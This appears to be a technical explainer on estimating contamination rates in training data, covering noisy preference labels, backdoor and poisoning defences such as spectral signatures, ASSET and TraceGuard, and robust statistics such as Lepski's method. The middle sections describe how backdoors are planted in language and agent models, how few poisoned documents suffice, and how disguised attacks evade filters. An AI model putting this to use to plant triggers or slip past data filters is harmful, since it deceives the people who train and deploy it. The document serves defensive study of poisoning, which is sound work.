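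The estimate assumes that a correctly trained model gives flipped pairs a likelihood close to zero (a tail assumption) and that the model can represent the clean preferences exactly. If both conditions hold, the loss in effect depends only on the clean pairs, which make up a share 1−ε of the data. Fujisawa and colleagues therefore multiply the model by a scale parameter ξ and find the value that fits best, which should be about 1−ε.

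For a given model, the best ξ works out as the mean of σ^γ divided by the mean of σ^(1+γ). Computed from the data, this ratio is never below 1, because likelihoods are never above 1, so it could never reveal any corruption. To bring it into range, Fujisawa and colleagues multiply it by the mean likelihood. Their printed formula uses likelihoods that have been divided by their sum, but the sums cancel and leave

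$$\hat\xi = \frac{\text{mean}(\sigma)\cdot\text{mean}(\sigma^{\gamma})}{\text{mean}(\sigma^{1+\gamma})}, \qquad \hat\varepsilon = 1-\hat\xi$$

The paper gives the estimated rate as the minimum of 0 and 1−ξ̂. "Minimum" must be a misprint for "maximum", because the paper also proves that ξ̂ is at most 1, which would make the minimum always zero.

If 80 of 100 pairs have the same likelihood and the other 20 have a likelihood of zero, ξ̂ is 0.8 and the estimated rate is 20%, as it should be. But the formula can also be written as

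$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{\text{covariance of } \sigma \text{ and } \sigma^{\gamma}}{\text{mean}(\sigma^{1+\gamma})}$$

so the estimate really measures how unequal the likelihoods are, whatever the cause. Suppose that no pair is flipped, but half have a likelihood of 0.9 and half are close calls with a likelihood of 0.5. The three means at γ = 2 are 0.7, 0.53 and 0.427, which gives ξ̂ = 0.87 and an estimated rate of 13%. Honest close calls count as corruption.

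An underconfident model causes the opposite error, making the estimate too low. Flipping a pair changes its likelihood from σ to 1−σ, so a flipped pair has a likelihood near zero only if the model is nearly certain of the right answer. If the true rate is 20%, likelihoods of 0.9 for clean pairs and 0.1 for flipped pairs give an estimate of 18%, while likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.3 give 9%.

Fujisawa and colleagues tested the estimate on pairs of film reviews after reversing a known share of 10,000 preferences. With γ = 2, the estimate was accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then levelled off. The table shows the results at a true rate of 40% for other values of γ. The last column applies the formula to the invented data above, in which half the pairs are close calls and none is flipped.

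| γ | Estimated rate (true rate 40%) | Flagged pairs that were flipped | Flipped pairs that were flagged | Estimated rate on clean data with close calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% | 8% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% | 13% |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 69% | 19% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% | 21% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% | 22% |

A user who did not know the true rate would have no way to choose between 24% and 44%. Setting γ = 6 gives the closest estimate here, but the same setting would give an estimate of 21% corruption for the invented clean data.

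The tests also favour the method because they contain few pairs that are hard to rank. Before reversing any pairs of film reviews, the experimenters discarded those in which both reviews were about equally positive. The estimates were nearly perfect in a second test, but the preferred answers in that test were GPT-4's replacements for low-quality answers, so reversed pairs were easy to recognise.

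### Is a quarter of Anthropic's dataset mislabelled?

Hölder-DPO estimated a corruption rate of about 25% in Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, with no artificial flips added. Removing the pairs it flagged improved the results of every training method that Fujisawa and colleagues tried. This shows that the flagged pairs were unhelpful for training, but not that they were mislabeled, since pairs with two almost equally good answers might be unhelpful too.

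The two flagged examples printed in the paper look deliberate. In one, the user asks how to snort cocaine, and in the other, where to hide a camera or tracker among somebody's belongings. Both answers offer some help in each case, and the annotator preferred the less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues call this a flip because the more informative answer is more helpful, but an annotator trying to avoid harm would have made the same choice.

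Agreement between annotators offers another way to estimate the rate. If every pair has a right answer and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability ε, two annotators agree with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

*Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an agreement rate of 63% among Anthropic's annotators, which implies a flip rate of 24.5%. The 63% may instead describe agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compared on 320 samples. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%.

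Two other projects give a sense of how much annotators normally agree. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports agreement rates for the screened annotators who labelled the training data and for a held-out group that did not take the screening test. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compares agreement among annotators who gave one overall preference with agreement among those who judged helpfulness and safety separately.

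| Annotators and task | Agreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless answers | 63% | 24.5% |
| OpenAI, training annotators | 72.6% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI, held-out annotators | 77.3% | 13.1% |
| Crowdworkers, one overall preference | 61.7% | 25.9% |
| Crowdworkers, helpfulness only | 69.0% | 19.2% |
| Crowdworkers, safety only | 66.5% | 21.3% |

The close match between 24.5% and Hölder-DPO's 25% is weak confirmation, because both calculations count honest disagreement as error. Splitting the question in two lowered the implied flip rate by 5 to 7 percentage points, probably because annotators no longer had to weigh helpfulness against safety. Anthropic's dataset covers the same two goals, and the flagged examples are cases where those goals conflict.

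Differences in taste alone could account for most of the 25%. Suppose that nobody makes a mistake but tastes differ, and the share of annotators who prefer the more popular answer is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. Two annotators will then agree on 67% of pairs, which the agreement formula converts into a flip rate of 21%. A model that predicted each of these shares exactly would give a Hölder-DPO estimate of 17% at γ = 2.

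The 25% figure is therefore better read as the share of the dataset that is mistaken or disputed. That would also help explain why robust DPO worked best on this dataset with an assumed flip rate of only 10%.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, find that inconsistency in two preference datasets is systematic and leans in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Independent flips with a fixed probability would rarely produce such a large shift, so a single flip rate describes data like these poorly, even if it matches the average rate.

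### Separating mistakes from close calls

A better estimator would leave room for honest disagreement. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator k a reliability ηₖ, the probability that a recorded choice matches what the annotator would have chosen without error. One minus the reliability is the annotator's flip rate. The method alternates between two steps:

1. For each pair, take the model's probability p for the recorded choice and compute the probability that the record is correct:

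$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}$$

2. Train the model with weight w on the recorded choice and 1−w on its reverse, and set each annotator's reliability to the average w of their records.

With a reliability of 0.8, a record that the model gives a probability of 0.9 gets w = 0.97, and one that it gives a probability of 0.1 gets w = 0.31. A record with a probability of 0.5 gets w = 0.8, the same as the reliability, so close calls do not count against the annotator.

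Cao and colleagues prove that repeating the second step recovers the true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. In practice the model learns those probabilities from the same unreliable records. If q is the share of records that favour an answer and P is the share of error-free choices that would favour it, then

$$2q - 1 = (2P-1)(2\eta-1)$$

A 74% majority in the records fits a true majority of 90% with 80% reliability as well as it fits a true majority of 74% with perfect reliability. Comparing annotators on the same pairs shows only their relative reliability. If one annotator's records lean towards the favoured answer twice as strongly as another's, their reliabilities could be 100% and 75%, or 80% and 65%. Choosing between these explanations depends on the restrictions that the model places on preferences, and a flexible language model places few.

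The estimate also depends on the starting value. Cao and colleagues allow initial reliabilities from 0.5 to 1, but a reliability that starts at exactly 1 stays there, because every w is then 1. An untrained model gives every answer a probability near 0.5, so the first update returns the user's starting guess. If the model memorises the records, the estimate will be that all of them are correct.

The evidence that the method improves training is mixed. In the paper's own tests, it raised win rates on a standard benchmark by up to 7 percentage points. *PLC-DPO* compared the method with ordinary DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, and found that it won 49.2% of the time.

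PLC-DPO divides each pair's weight between three treatments: keeping the preference, reversing it, or regarding the pair as a tie. The average weight on reversal is a poor estimate of the flip rate. It was 26.5% when the experimenters had flipped 5% of pairs and 47% when they had flipped 30%. This is partly because the method compares each pair's margin with a running average. Many pairs always fall below that average, and the formula shifts their weight towards reversal regardless of the noise level. The paper warns against using the weights to audit a dataset. The weight on ties does rise with human disagreement, but only from 8.1% for pairs on which annotators were unanimous to 10.0% for pairs that most of them called a tie.

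Estimators of flip rates usually also assume that fewer than half of the records are wrong. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human preferences contradicted the intended reward 60% of the time in one robot-control dataset and 55% in another. Records with a 60% flip rate look the same as records from the opposite goal with a 40% flip rate. An estimator that assumes most records are correct would report 40%, and the robot would be trained towards the wrong goal.

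Recent work on reward models, which score answers for use in later training, uses outside information to estimate flip rates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes methods that identify these rates by assuming a causal structure for the data, or by requiring the rates to follow the data's geometry. *CleanRM* (2026) lets the flip rate differ from one answer to the next. It notes that such rates generally cannot be identified from noisy feedback alone, and calibrates them with a small set of clean labels.

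## Deciding how much to remove when poisoned examples look normal

Estimators based on residuals, losses or likelihoods work only if corrupt examples fit the model badly, and an attacker can avoid that. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to fail on particular inputs, such as one photograph. In backdoor poisoning, the model fails whenever an input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, such as a phrase or a sound. In both cases, the model behaves normally on other inputs. The model learns the trigger like any other useful pattern, so the poisoned examples end up fitting well.

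In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands* (2023), Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues added a quiet clap to 5,407 of 85,511 recordings of spoken words (6.3%) and labelled those 5,407 "left". The trained model classified 99.75% of test recordings with the clap as "left". Its accuracy on recordings without the clap works out at about 94.6%, the same as that of a model trained on clean data.

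Trimming the examples with the highest loss can increase the share of poisoned data. As Pan, Zeng and colleagues note in *ASSET* (2023), backdoor examples may reach a low loss early in training, so trimming by loss could keep them and discard clean ones.

### Removing a multiple of an assumed rate

An early defence, from Tran, Li and Madry's *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), looks for the trigger's effect inside the trained network. Before a network picks a label, it turns each example into a list of numbers, called a representation. Poisoned examples share a trigger, which tends to push their representations in the same direction. The defence finds the direction in which the representations vary most, scores each example by how far out it lies along that direction, and removes the highest scorers. The user supplies an assumed poisoning rate, and the method removes a multiple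 of that share to allow for clean examples that also score highly. In the original experiments, this removed many of the poisoned examples, and often all of them. The error rate on inputs with the trigger fell to within 1% of a clean model's.

Removing extra examples doesn't help if the scores don't distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images that look like clean images of their labelled class. The method was given the class to search and removed 135 images when 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found almost half.

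When the trigger was a clap, the same method removed 70% of the poisoned recordings and 43% of the clean ones. The contamination rate fell from 6.3% to about 3.4%, but the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

### Letting the data set the cutoff

Pan and colleagues argue that an accurate estimate of the rate is hard to get in practice, and that older detectors are very sensitive to it. Their method, ASSET, uses a small trusted sample without labels (1,000 images in the experiments) and assumes that at most half of the training set is poisoned. It trains a detector network by alternating between two steps:

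1. Adjust the network to lower a certain loss on the trusted sample.
2. Adjust it to raise the same loss on the training set.

The two adjustments roughly cancel out for clean training examples. Nothing offsets the second adjustment for poisoned examples, so they end up with a high loss. But if poisoned examples are rare, the second adjustment acts almost entirely on clean data. ASSET therefore uses a smaller network to pick out the most suspicious examples in each batch and applies the second adjustment only to those.

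To identify high losses, ASSET fits a single bell curve to the half of the examples with the lowest losses, which should all be clean. It then removes every example whose loss has a density below 0.000001 under that curve. Fitting a mixture of two bell curves often fails because, when few examples are poisoned, both curves end up fitting the clean ones.

Setting aside half of the data also removes the upper part of the clean losses. If the clean losses followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the fitted curve would have a standard deviation of only 0.60 and its centre would be 0.80 too low. The cutoff would then reject about 1% of a clean dataset, whereas a curve fitted to all the clean losses would reject almost nothing. Pan and colleagues argue that training packs the clean losses so tightly that the fitted curve hardly changes. If they are wrong in a particular case, the error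 could easily exceed the true poisoning rate, which was as low as 0.05% in their tests.

The ASSET paper reports that ASSET was the only one of eight detectors that worked reliably across all 56 combinations of attack and training method. The older detectors did badly when the share of poisoned examples was very low or very high.

### Counting agreement between rankings

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) filters image-text datasets without using a trusted sample. Any one poisoned pair may look normal, but a small group of them has to push the model towards the same behaviour, so the pairs are likely to have something in common. For example, many unrelated photographs might have the same unusual phrase in their captions.

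TraceGuard uses existing image and text networks to find each pair's ten nearest neighbours, and computes six features:

- whether pairs with similar images also have similar texts;
- whether pairs with similar texts also have similar images;
- whether going from image neighbours to text neighbours leads to the same pairs as going the other way round;
- how much less similar the neighbours are in one medium than in the other;
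- how common the most frequent phrase in the text is across the dataset;
- how much better the text matches those of its image neighbours after deleting a phrase.

It then decides what to remove as follows:

1. Combine the features into five rankings of the whole dataset by suspicion.
2. For each pair, count how many of the five rankings place it in their top 10%.
3. Choose as the base ranking the one whose top pairs have the highest counts, subject to some checks on repeated phrases.
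4. Choose what share p of the base ranking to treat as suspicious, from a list that runs from 1% to 70%.
5. Refine the resulting set, as described below.

In step 4, TraceGuard computes a contrast c for each share on the list: the average count among the top p of the ranking minus the average count among the rest. It considers only shares with a contrast of at least 1, and picks the one with the largest value of

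$$p\,(c - 2)$$

If no share qualifies, the default is 1%. The table gives an example with invented averages. The average count over the whole dataset is 0.5, because each of the five rankings flags a tenth of the pairs.

| Share p | Average count in the top p | Average count in the rest | Contrast c | p(c − 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 | 0.46 | 3.54 | 0.015 |
| 5% | 3.8 | 0.33 | 3.47 | 0.074 |
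| 10% | 3.0 | 0.22 | 2.78 | 0.078 |
| 15% | 2.3 | 0.18 | 2.12 | 0.018 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 0.15 | 1.75 | −0.050 |

The rule picks 10%. It would pick 10% even if all the poisoned pairs were in the top 5%, because multiplying by p favors larger sets as long as the contrast stays well above 2.

If each ranking flags exactly a tenth of the pairs, the rule also has an upper limit on how much it can remove. The average count in the top p cannot exceed 0.5/p, so p(c − 2) is negative for every share above 25%, and shares of 60% and 70% cannot reach a contrast of 1. Larger removals have to come from the refinement.

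The refinement searches for phrases that recur in the suspicious set but are rare in the full dataset. All pairs that contain such a phrase form an alternative set, whatever their rank. If there is no such phrase, TraceGuard searches for a sharp drop in one of the features near the top of a ranking and takes the pairs above the drop. It removes the alternative set with the highest contrast, or the original set if no alternative qualifies.

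This refinement step can matter more than the choice of p. Against an attack called MP-Nav, the initial set contained 5% of the poisoned pairs and 20.1% of the clean ones. After refinement, TraceGuard removed all of the poisoned pairs and only 4.4% of the clean ones, a combination that changing the cutoff could not have achieved.

On average over 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. After TraceGuard filtered the data, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

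TraceGuard can also remove much more data when more of it is poisoned. When pairs poisoned by the BadCLIP++ attack made up 20% of a dataset, TraceGuard removed 20.07% of the data, including every poisoned pair, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.2% to 4.0%. Removing a fixed 5% left the success rate at 97.6%.

### How much the removed share reveals

Other tests by Li and colleagues show that the share removed is not a good estimate of the contamination rate, despite the match between 20.07% and 20%. The rates of 0.3% and 5% in the table follow from the published recall, false positive rate and share removed.

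| Dataset | True rate | Share removed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, no poison (three datasets) | 0% | 5–10% | – |
| Four sources mixed, no poison | 0% | 20% | – |
| BadCLIP++ | 0.3% | 5% | 100% |
| BadCLIP++, disguised to evade TraceGuard | 0.3% | 5% | 1% |
| BadCLIP++, series with varying rates | four rates below 5% | 10% | 0% |
| BadCLIP++, same series | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 5% | 10% | 100% |
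| TokenSwap | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| TokenSwap | 50% | 50% | 92% |

When TraceGuard removes 20% of a dataset, the user cannot tell whether a fifth of the data is poisoned or none of it is. TraceGuard also cannot identify a dataset as clean, because the rule in step 4 always returns at least 1%. The clustering filter that Thebaud and colleagues built for speech similarly removed 5.45% of the recordings when none were poisoned.

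False alarms can fall mostly on one source. TraceGuard removed 5% of the clean dataset CC3M when run on that dataset alone, but 41% of the CC3M pairs when they were mixed with equal numbers of clean pairs from three other collections. It removed only 6% of the pairs from one of the other collections. Anyone who pools data from many contributors could therefore lose much of an honest contributor's data because it differs from the rest.

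At all four nonzero poisoning rates below 5% in the BadCLIP++ series, TraceGuard discarded a tenth of the data and missed every poisoned pair. The low rates cannot fully explain this, because TraceGuard found all the poisoned pairs in the main test, where the rate was about 0.3%. The series used newly sampled datasets, and the features may separate poisoned pairs from clean ones in one sample but not in another. The features also depend on the networks that compute them. Recall against BadCLIP++ was 100% with one alternative image and text network and 1% with another.

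An attacker who knows the method can exploit these weaknesses, though doing so sometimes weakens the attack. The disguised version of BadCLIP++ in the table escaped detection, but it succeeded only 8% of the time even without a defence, compared with 87% for the original. Varying the wording of Text-Guided Backdoor did not weaken it. With two alternative phrases, recall fell from 100% to 13% and the success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

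### A correct rate can select the wrong examples

Li and colleagues also compared TraceGuard with a cutoff set to the true rate. When TokenSwap had poisoned 50% of the data, both methods removed half of the data. TraceGuard found 92.1% of the poisoned pairs, while the cutoff found 50.8%, about what random removal would find. The attack succeeded 4.4% of the time after TraceGuard and 20.3% after the cutoff. The cutoff removed the right number of pairs, but the ranking it used did not put the poisoned ones at the top.

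With a better ranking, knowing the poisoning rate can determine whether the defense works. When an attack called Concept-Guided Backdoor made up 20% of the data, TraceGuard found only 3.4% of the poisoned pairs, and the attack still succeeded 90% of the time. Setting the cutoff at the true rate reduced the success rate to 0.01%.

### A few missed examples can sustain an attack

An attack can still succeed after a filter finds most of the poisoned examples. Against ToxicTextCLIP, TraceGuard found 91.3% of the poisoned pairs, but the attack's success rate was 94.0% after filtering, compared with 93.1% before. In a follow-up with one training run per condition, removing only the poisoned pairs that TraceGuard had found left the success rate at 79.0%, while removing every poisoned pair lowered it to 1.6%. The published recall figures are consistent with a total of 900 poisoned pairs, so the roughly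 78 that TraceGuard missed, in a dataset of about 100,000, were enough for the attack to keep working.

In the same follow-up, removing the pairs TraceGuard actually selected, which included about 4% of the clean pairs, left the attack's success rate at 91.7%. Discarding clean data may have strengthened the attack by leaving less to dilute the remaining poison, but the results come from single runs, so the difference could be chance.

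The speech experiments give a rough idea of how the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned recordings left in the data. The clustering filter missed about 15 of the 5,407 recordings with a clap, and the attack succeeded 0.25% of the time. With music as the trigger, the filter missed about 75 and the attack succeeded 21% of the time. With a dog's bark, it missed about 130 and the attack succeeded 22% of the time. Thebaud and colleagues also deliberately left different numbers of clap recordings in the data, and found that a few dozen, less than 0.1% of the training set, were enough to raise the success rate sharply.

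### Counts that hardly depend on the size of the dataset

Researchers used to describe attacks on language models by the percentage of training data the attacker controls. If attacks needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

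The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so reducing the poisoning rate by a factor of more than 20 had little effect on the outcome. A separate experiment on a model with 6.9 billion parameters varied the rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

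The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an already trained model to a task. When Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the same number of poisoned examples remained about as effective.

Later work supports the idea of a threshold number of poisoned examples, but the threshold differs between studies. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) finds one near 50 in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, for models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden action in a model that uses software tools. None succeeded with fewer than about 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The success rate showed no steady trend with the share of poisoned data. The number needed therefore seems roughly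 constant for a given attack and kind of training, but no single figure, such as 250, applies to every case.

Harder behaviours may need far more poisoned documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to get a computer-operating model to run a harmful command. In a single series of runs, 20% of test prompts produced the command at least once in 32 attempts when 0.1% of the original training text was poisoned. Only 1.4% did at 0.0005%, which was still 2,500 documents, ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish. Because the dataset size was fixed, the number and share of poisoned documents fell together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It does show that such a backdoor can survive the later stages of training on clean data. Souly and colleagues had not tested this, and had found only that further training on clean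 text gradually weakened their backdoor.

### When the rate still measures the danger

For corruption that merely makes a model worse in general, the rate remains the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with a controlled share of corrupted tokens, the word fragments that such models read. They measured the relative increase Δ in perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts clean text, and found approximately

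$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it trains. Under this formula, diluting a fixed amount of corrupted text with more clean text reduces the harm. If a were 2, the value that a smooth theory predicts, doubling the clean text would cut the damage to about a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare examples that carry much of the useful information.

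Extra clean data can also protect against targeted attacks if the defence is built to use it. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no defence on a dataset of N examples can tolerate more than N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. They prove this for several simple tasks. The limit is about 1/n of the dataset, however large the dataset is.

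One way to approach the limit is to split the data into N/n parts, train a model on each, and take a majority vote of their predictions. With n = 1,000, a dataset of 100,000 examples gives 100 models. Each added poisoned example can affect only one model, so overturning a unanimous vote takes about 50 of them. With a million examples, it takes about 500. In ordinary training, one model is trained on all the poisoned examples, which is why the clean data did little to protect the models that Souly and colleagues trained. Training hundreds of large language models on small slices of the data would be very expensive, and each would be much weaker than one trained on all of it.

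For an ordinary model that might contain a backdoor, the number of poisoned examples left after filtering is therefore a better guide to the danger than the rate. The next table assumes that 0.1% of the documents are poisoned and that a filter matches TraceGuard's average recall of 98.4%.

| Documents in the dataset | Poisoned before filtering | Poisoned after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 16 |
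| 10 million | 10,000 | 160 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1,600 |

The contamination rate after filtering is about 0.0017% in every row, but only the largest dataset still contains more than the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish attack. The filter would need a recall above 99.75% to bring that dataset below 250.

Multiplying an estimated rate by the dataset's size gives a count, but it also multiplies the error. In a dataset of 10 million documents, an error of 0.1 percentage points is 10,000 documents, 40 times as many as that attack needed. The best estimators in the earlier sections had average errors of one or more percentage points in most tests, so a near-zero estimate from any of them gives almost no information about whether a large dataset contains a backdoor.

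## Learning without committing to a rate

A user who only wants a good estimate of a mean or a regression coefficient often doesn't need to know the contamination rate. Some estimators never use it, and a simple search removes the need to know it for most of the others. But without the rate, it is much harder to say how far off the estimate might be.

The median can be computed without knowing the corruption rate. In the earlier example of 900 clean numbers centred on 0 and 100 corrupt ones equal to 5, the mean is 0.50 and the median is about 0.14. The median would still be about 0.14 if each corrupt number were a million instead of 5.

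Its error does depend on the rate, however. Suppose the clean data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The worst corruption puts every bad value on the same side, and with unlimited data the median is then off by

$$\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the point with a share q of the bell curve below it. The error is 0.05 at a rate of 4%, 0.14 at 10% and 0.32 at 20%. For finite samples, Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give a bound that holds with 95% probability when the sample is large and the rate is small:

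$$|\text{median} - \text{true mean}| \le \sqrt{2.1\pi}\left(\frac{1.36}{\sqrt n} + \varepsilon\right)$$

For 1,000 records and a rate of 4%, the bound is 0.21.

Medians work less well when each record has many measurements. With 100 measurements and a corruption rate of 10%, each median can be off by 0.14 standard deviations, which puts the combined estimate 1.4 standard deviations from the true centre. Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020) point out in *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* that discarding distant records does not solve the problem. Clean records with 100 measurements typically lie about 10 standard deviations from the centre. If a tenth of the records are corrupted and sit at that distance in the same direction, none of them looks unusually distant, but they move the mean by 1 standard deviation.

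Dalalyan and Minasyan's estimator weights the records to minimize the data's spread in its widest direction, takes the weighted mean, and repeats. No weight may exceed 1/(n(1−ε)), which stops the method from relying on a handful of records. Because this cap depends on the corruption rate ε, the user has to supply a rate.

### Lepski's method

Lepski's method, which dates from the early 1990s, removes the need to supply that rate. It requires an estimator with a known error radius: at an assumed rate, the estimate lies within that radius of the truth with high probability, as long as the true rate is no higher. The steps are:

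1. List candidate rates, starting near the highest one the estimator can tolerate and making each a fixed fraction of the one before.
2. Run the estimator at each candidate rate.
3. Draw a ball around each estimate with the radius for that rate. In one dimension the ball is an interval.
4. Starting from the highest rate, add the balls one at a time for as long as they all share at least one point.
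5. Return the estimate for the last rate at which they do.

The table gives an example with four candidate rates.

| Assumed rate | Estimate | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.40 | −0.36 to 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.20 | −0.17 to 0.23 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.16 |
| 2.5% | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 to 0.40 |

The intervals for 20%, 10% and 5% all overlap from −0.04 to 0.16. The interval for 2.5% lies inside the one for 20% but does not overlap the other two, so the method stops and returns 0.06.

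To see why this works, suppose the true rate is 4%. The intervals for 20%, 10% and 5% then all contain the true value, so they share a point and the method cannot stop before 5%. It might go on to a lower rate, whose interval could miss the true value, but that interval is narrower and must still overlap the one for 5%. The returned estimate is therefore at most 0.10, the radius at 5%, from a point in both intervals. That point is at most 0.10 from the 5% estimate, which is at most 0.10 from the true value, so the total error is at most 0.30.

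Dalalyan and Minasyan prove that not knowing the rate makes their estimator less accurate by only this factor of 3. (Their printed theorem gives an upper limit on the probability of success, but they must mean a lower limit.) For a million records with 100 measurements each, halving the rate each time takes only six or seven runs, and multiplying it by 0.9 takes about 44. The smaller steps also allow for more corruption, up to about 25% instead of 14%, because the first candidate rate is closer to the estimator's own limit of 28%.

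Jain and colleagues show that the same search works for any estimator with a known error radius. Returning a point that all the remaining balls share, instead of the centre of the last one, reduces the error bound to twice the radius at the true rate. No method can do better in general. Suppose the estimate is 0 with a radius of 1 at a high rate, and 1.01 with a radius of 0.01 at a low rate. If the low rate is right, the truth may be 1, so the answer has to be very close to 1. But if only the high rate is right, the truth may be −1, and the same answer is off by almost 2, which is twice the radius at that rate.

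### What the search still needs

The user has to know the numerical values of the radii. Doubling them in the example would make all four intervals share the points from 0.25 to 0.26, and the method would return 0.35 instead of 0.06. The guarantee would still hold, but with radii twice as large. But theory often gives only the general form of a radius. Dalalyan and Minasyan, for example, prove that the constant in their radius exists but don't give its value. They give explicit constants for a related bound on the average error, but at a rate of 5% that bound is about 1.3 standard deviations even with unlimited data.

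The search can also fail when the spread of the clean data is unknown. In an example based on one from Jain and colleagues, 90% of the values are 0 and 10% are 21. The true mean is 2.1 if all the data are clean, but 0 if clean values are always 0 and the other tenth is corrupt. An estimator given either the corruption rate or the spread of the clean data could get both cases right, but one given neither cannot. Assuming that the clean data follow a bell curve helps, because the user can then estimate the spread robustly.

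Some estimators may not need the search. Anderson and Phillips fixed the true rate at 20% and varied the assumed rate from 1% to 46% for five estimators of a mean. Four of them had nearly the same error throughout. The exception, PGD, got worse when the assumed rate was too low. One of the four, a filter, removes fewer points per round at a low assumed rate but runs for more rounds, because it stops only when its test no longer detects corruption.

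### Why the selected rate is not an estimate

Lepski's method stopped at 5% in the example, but the true rate could be 20%. In that case, only the widest interval would be sure to contain the true value, which could be anywhere from −0.36 to 0.44. The narrower intervals could all miss it even though they agree with one another, because corruption can move them all in the same direction. If the corrupt values instead lay evenly on both sides of the centre, every estimate could be close to 0, and the method would select the lowest rate on its list however much of the data was corrupt.

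The point at which the method stops gives a lower limit on the true rate. If the true rate were 2.5% or less, all four intervals would contain the true value and so would overlap. They don't, so the true rate is above 2.5%, provided the radii are right. Like other methods that use only the data, this one gives no upper limit, so the radius at the selected rate is not a valid margin of error.

### The price of a valid confidence interval

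Luo and Gao work out how narrow a confidence interval can be if it has to be valid at every rate up to 5%. They assume Huber contamination and clean data that follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 1. The width of the best interval is of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}$$

whereas the error of the best estimate is of order 1/√n + ε. With a million clean records, and ignoring constants, this is 0.27 against 0.001. The interval is wide even though nothing is wrong with the data, because the user cannot rule out that something is. More data hardly helps. Halving the 0.27 would take 10²⁴ records, while halving the error of the estimate takes four million.

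The reason is that a contaminated bell curve with a shifted mean can look like a clean one centred on 0. Suppose 95% of the data follow a bell curve centred on r. To complete the disguise, the corrupt 5% must supply the difference

$$\varphi(x) - 0.95\,\varphi(x-r)$$

at every point x, where φ is the height of the bell curve. This is possible only where the difference is not negative, which means for

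$$x \le \frac{\log(1/0.95)}{r} + \frac{r}{2}$$

Corruption can hide a shift of 0.01 in the mean perfectly up to x = 5.13. Only 13% of clean samples of a million records contain a value beyond that point, and even there the mismatch is slight. An interval that is valid for both clean and corrupted data must therefore usually include 0.01 when the data are clean and the true mean is 0. By symmetry, it must usually include −0.01 too, so it is usually at least 0.02 wide. The textbook interval for clean data is 0.004 wide. With a trillion records, corruption could still hide a shift of about 0.007.

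These widths are far below 0.27 because the formula leaves out a factor that depends on the maximum rate. Luo and Gao also give a version that includes it, for maximum rates up to 5%:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{\sqrt{\log(n\varepsilon_{\max}^2+e)}} + \frac{\varepsilon_{\max}}{\sqrt{\log(\varepsilon_{\max}/\varepsilon+e)}}$$

For a million clean records, this gives 0.019 if the assumed maximum share of corrupt records is 5% and 0.006 if it is 1%, so a user who can justify a lower maximum gains a lot. If the maximum is 5% and 1% of the records are actually corrupt, it gives 0.054, compared with 0.051 from treating 5% as the true rate. On these figures, adapting to the data helps only when the data are very nearly clean.

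### Building the interval from the tails

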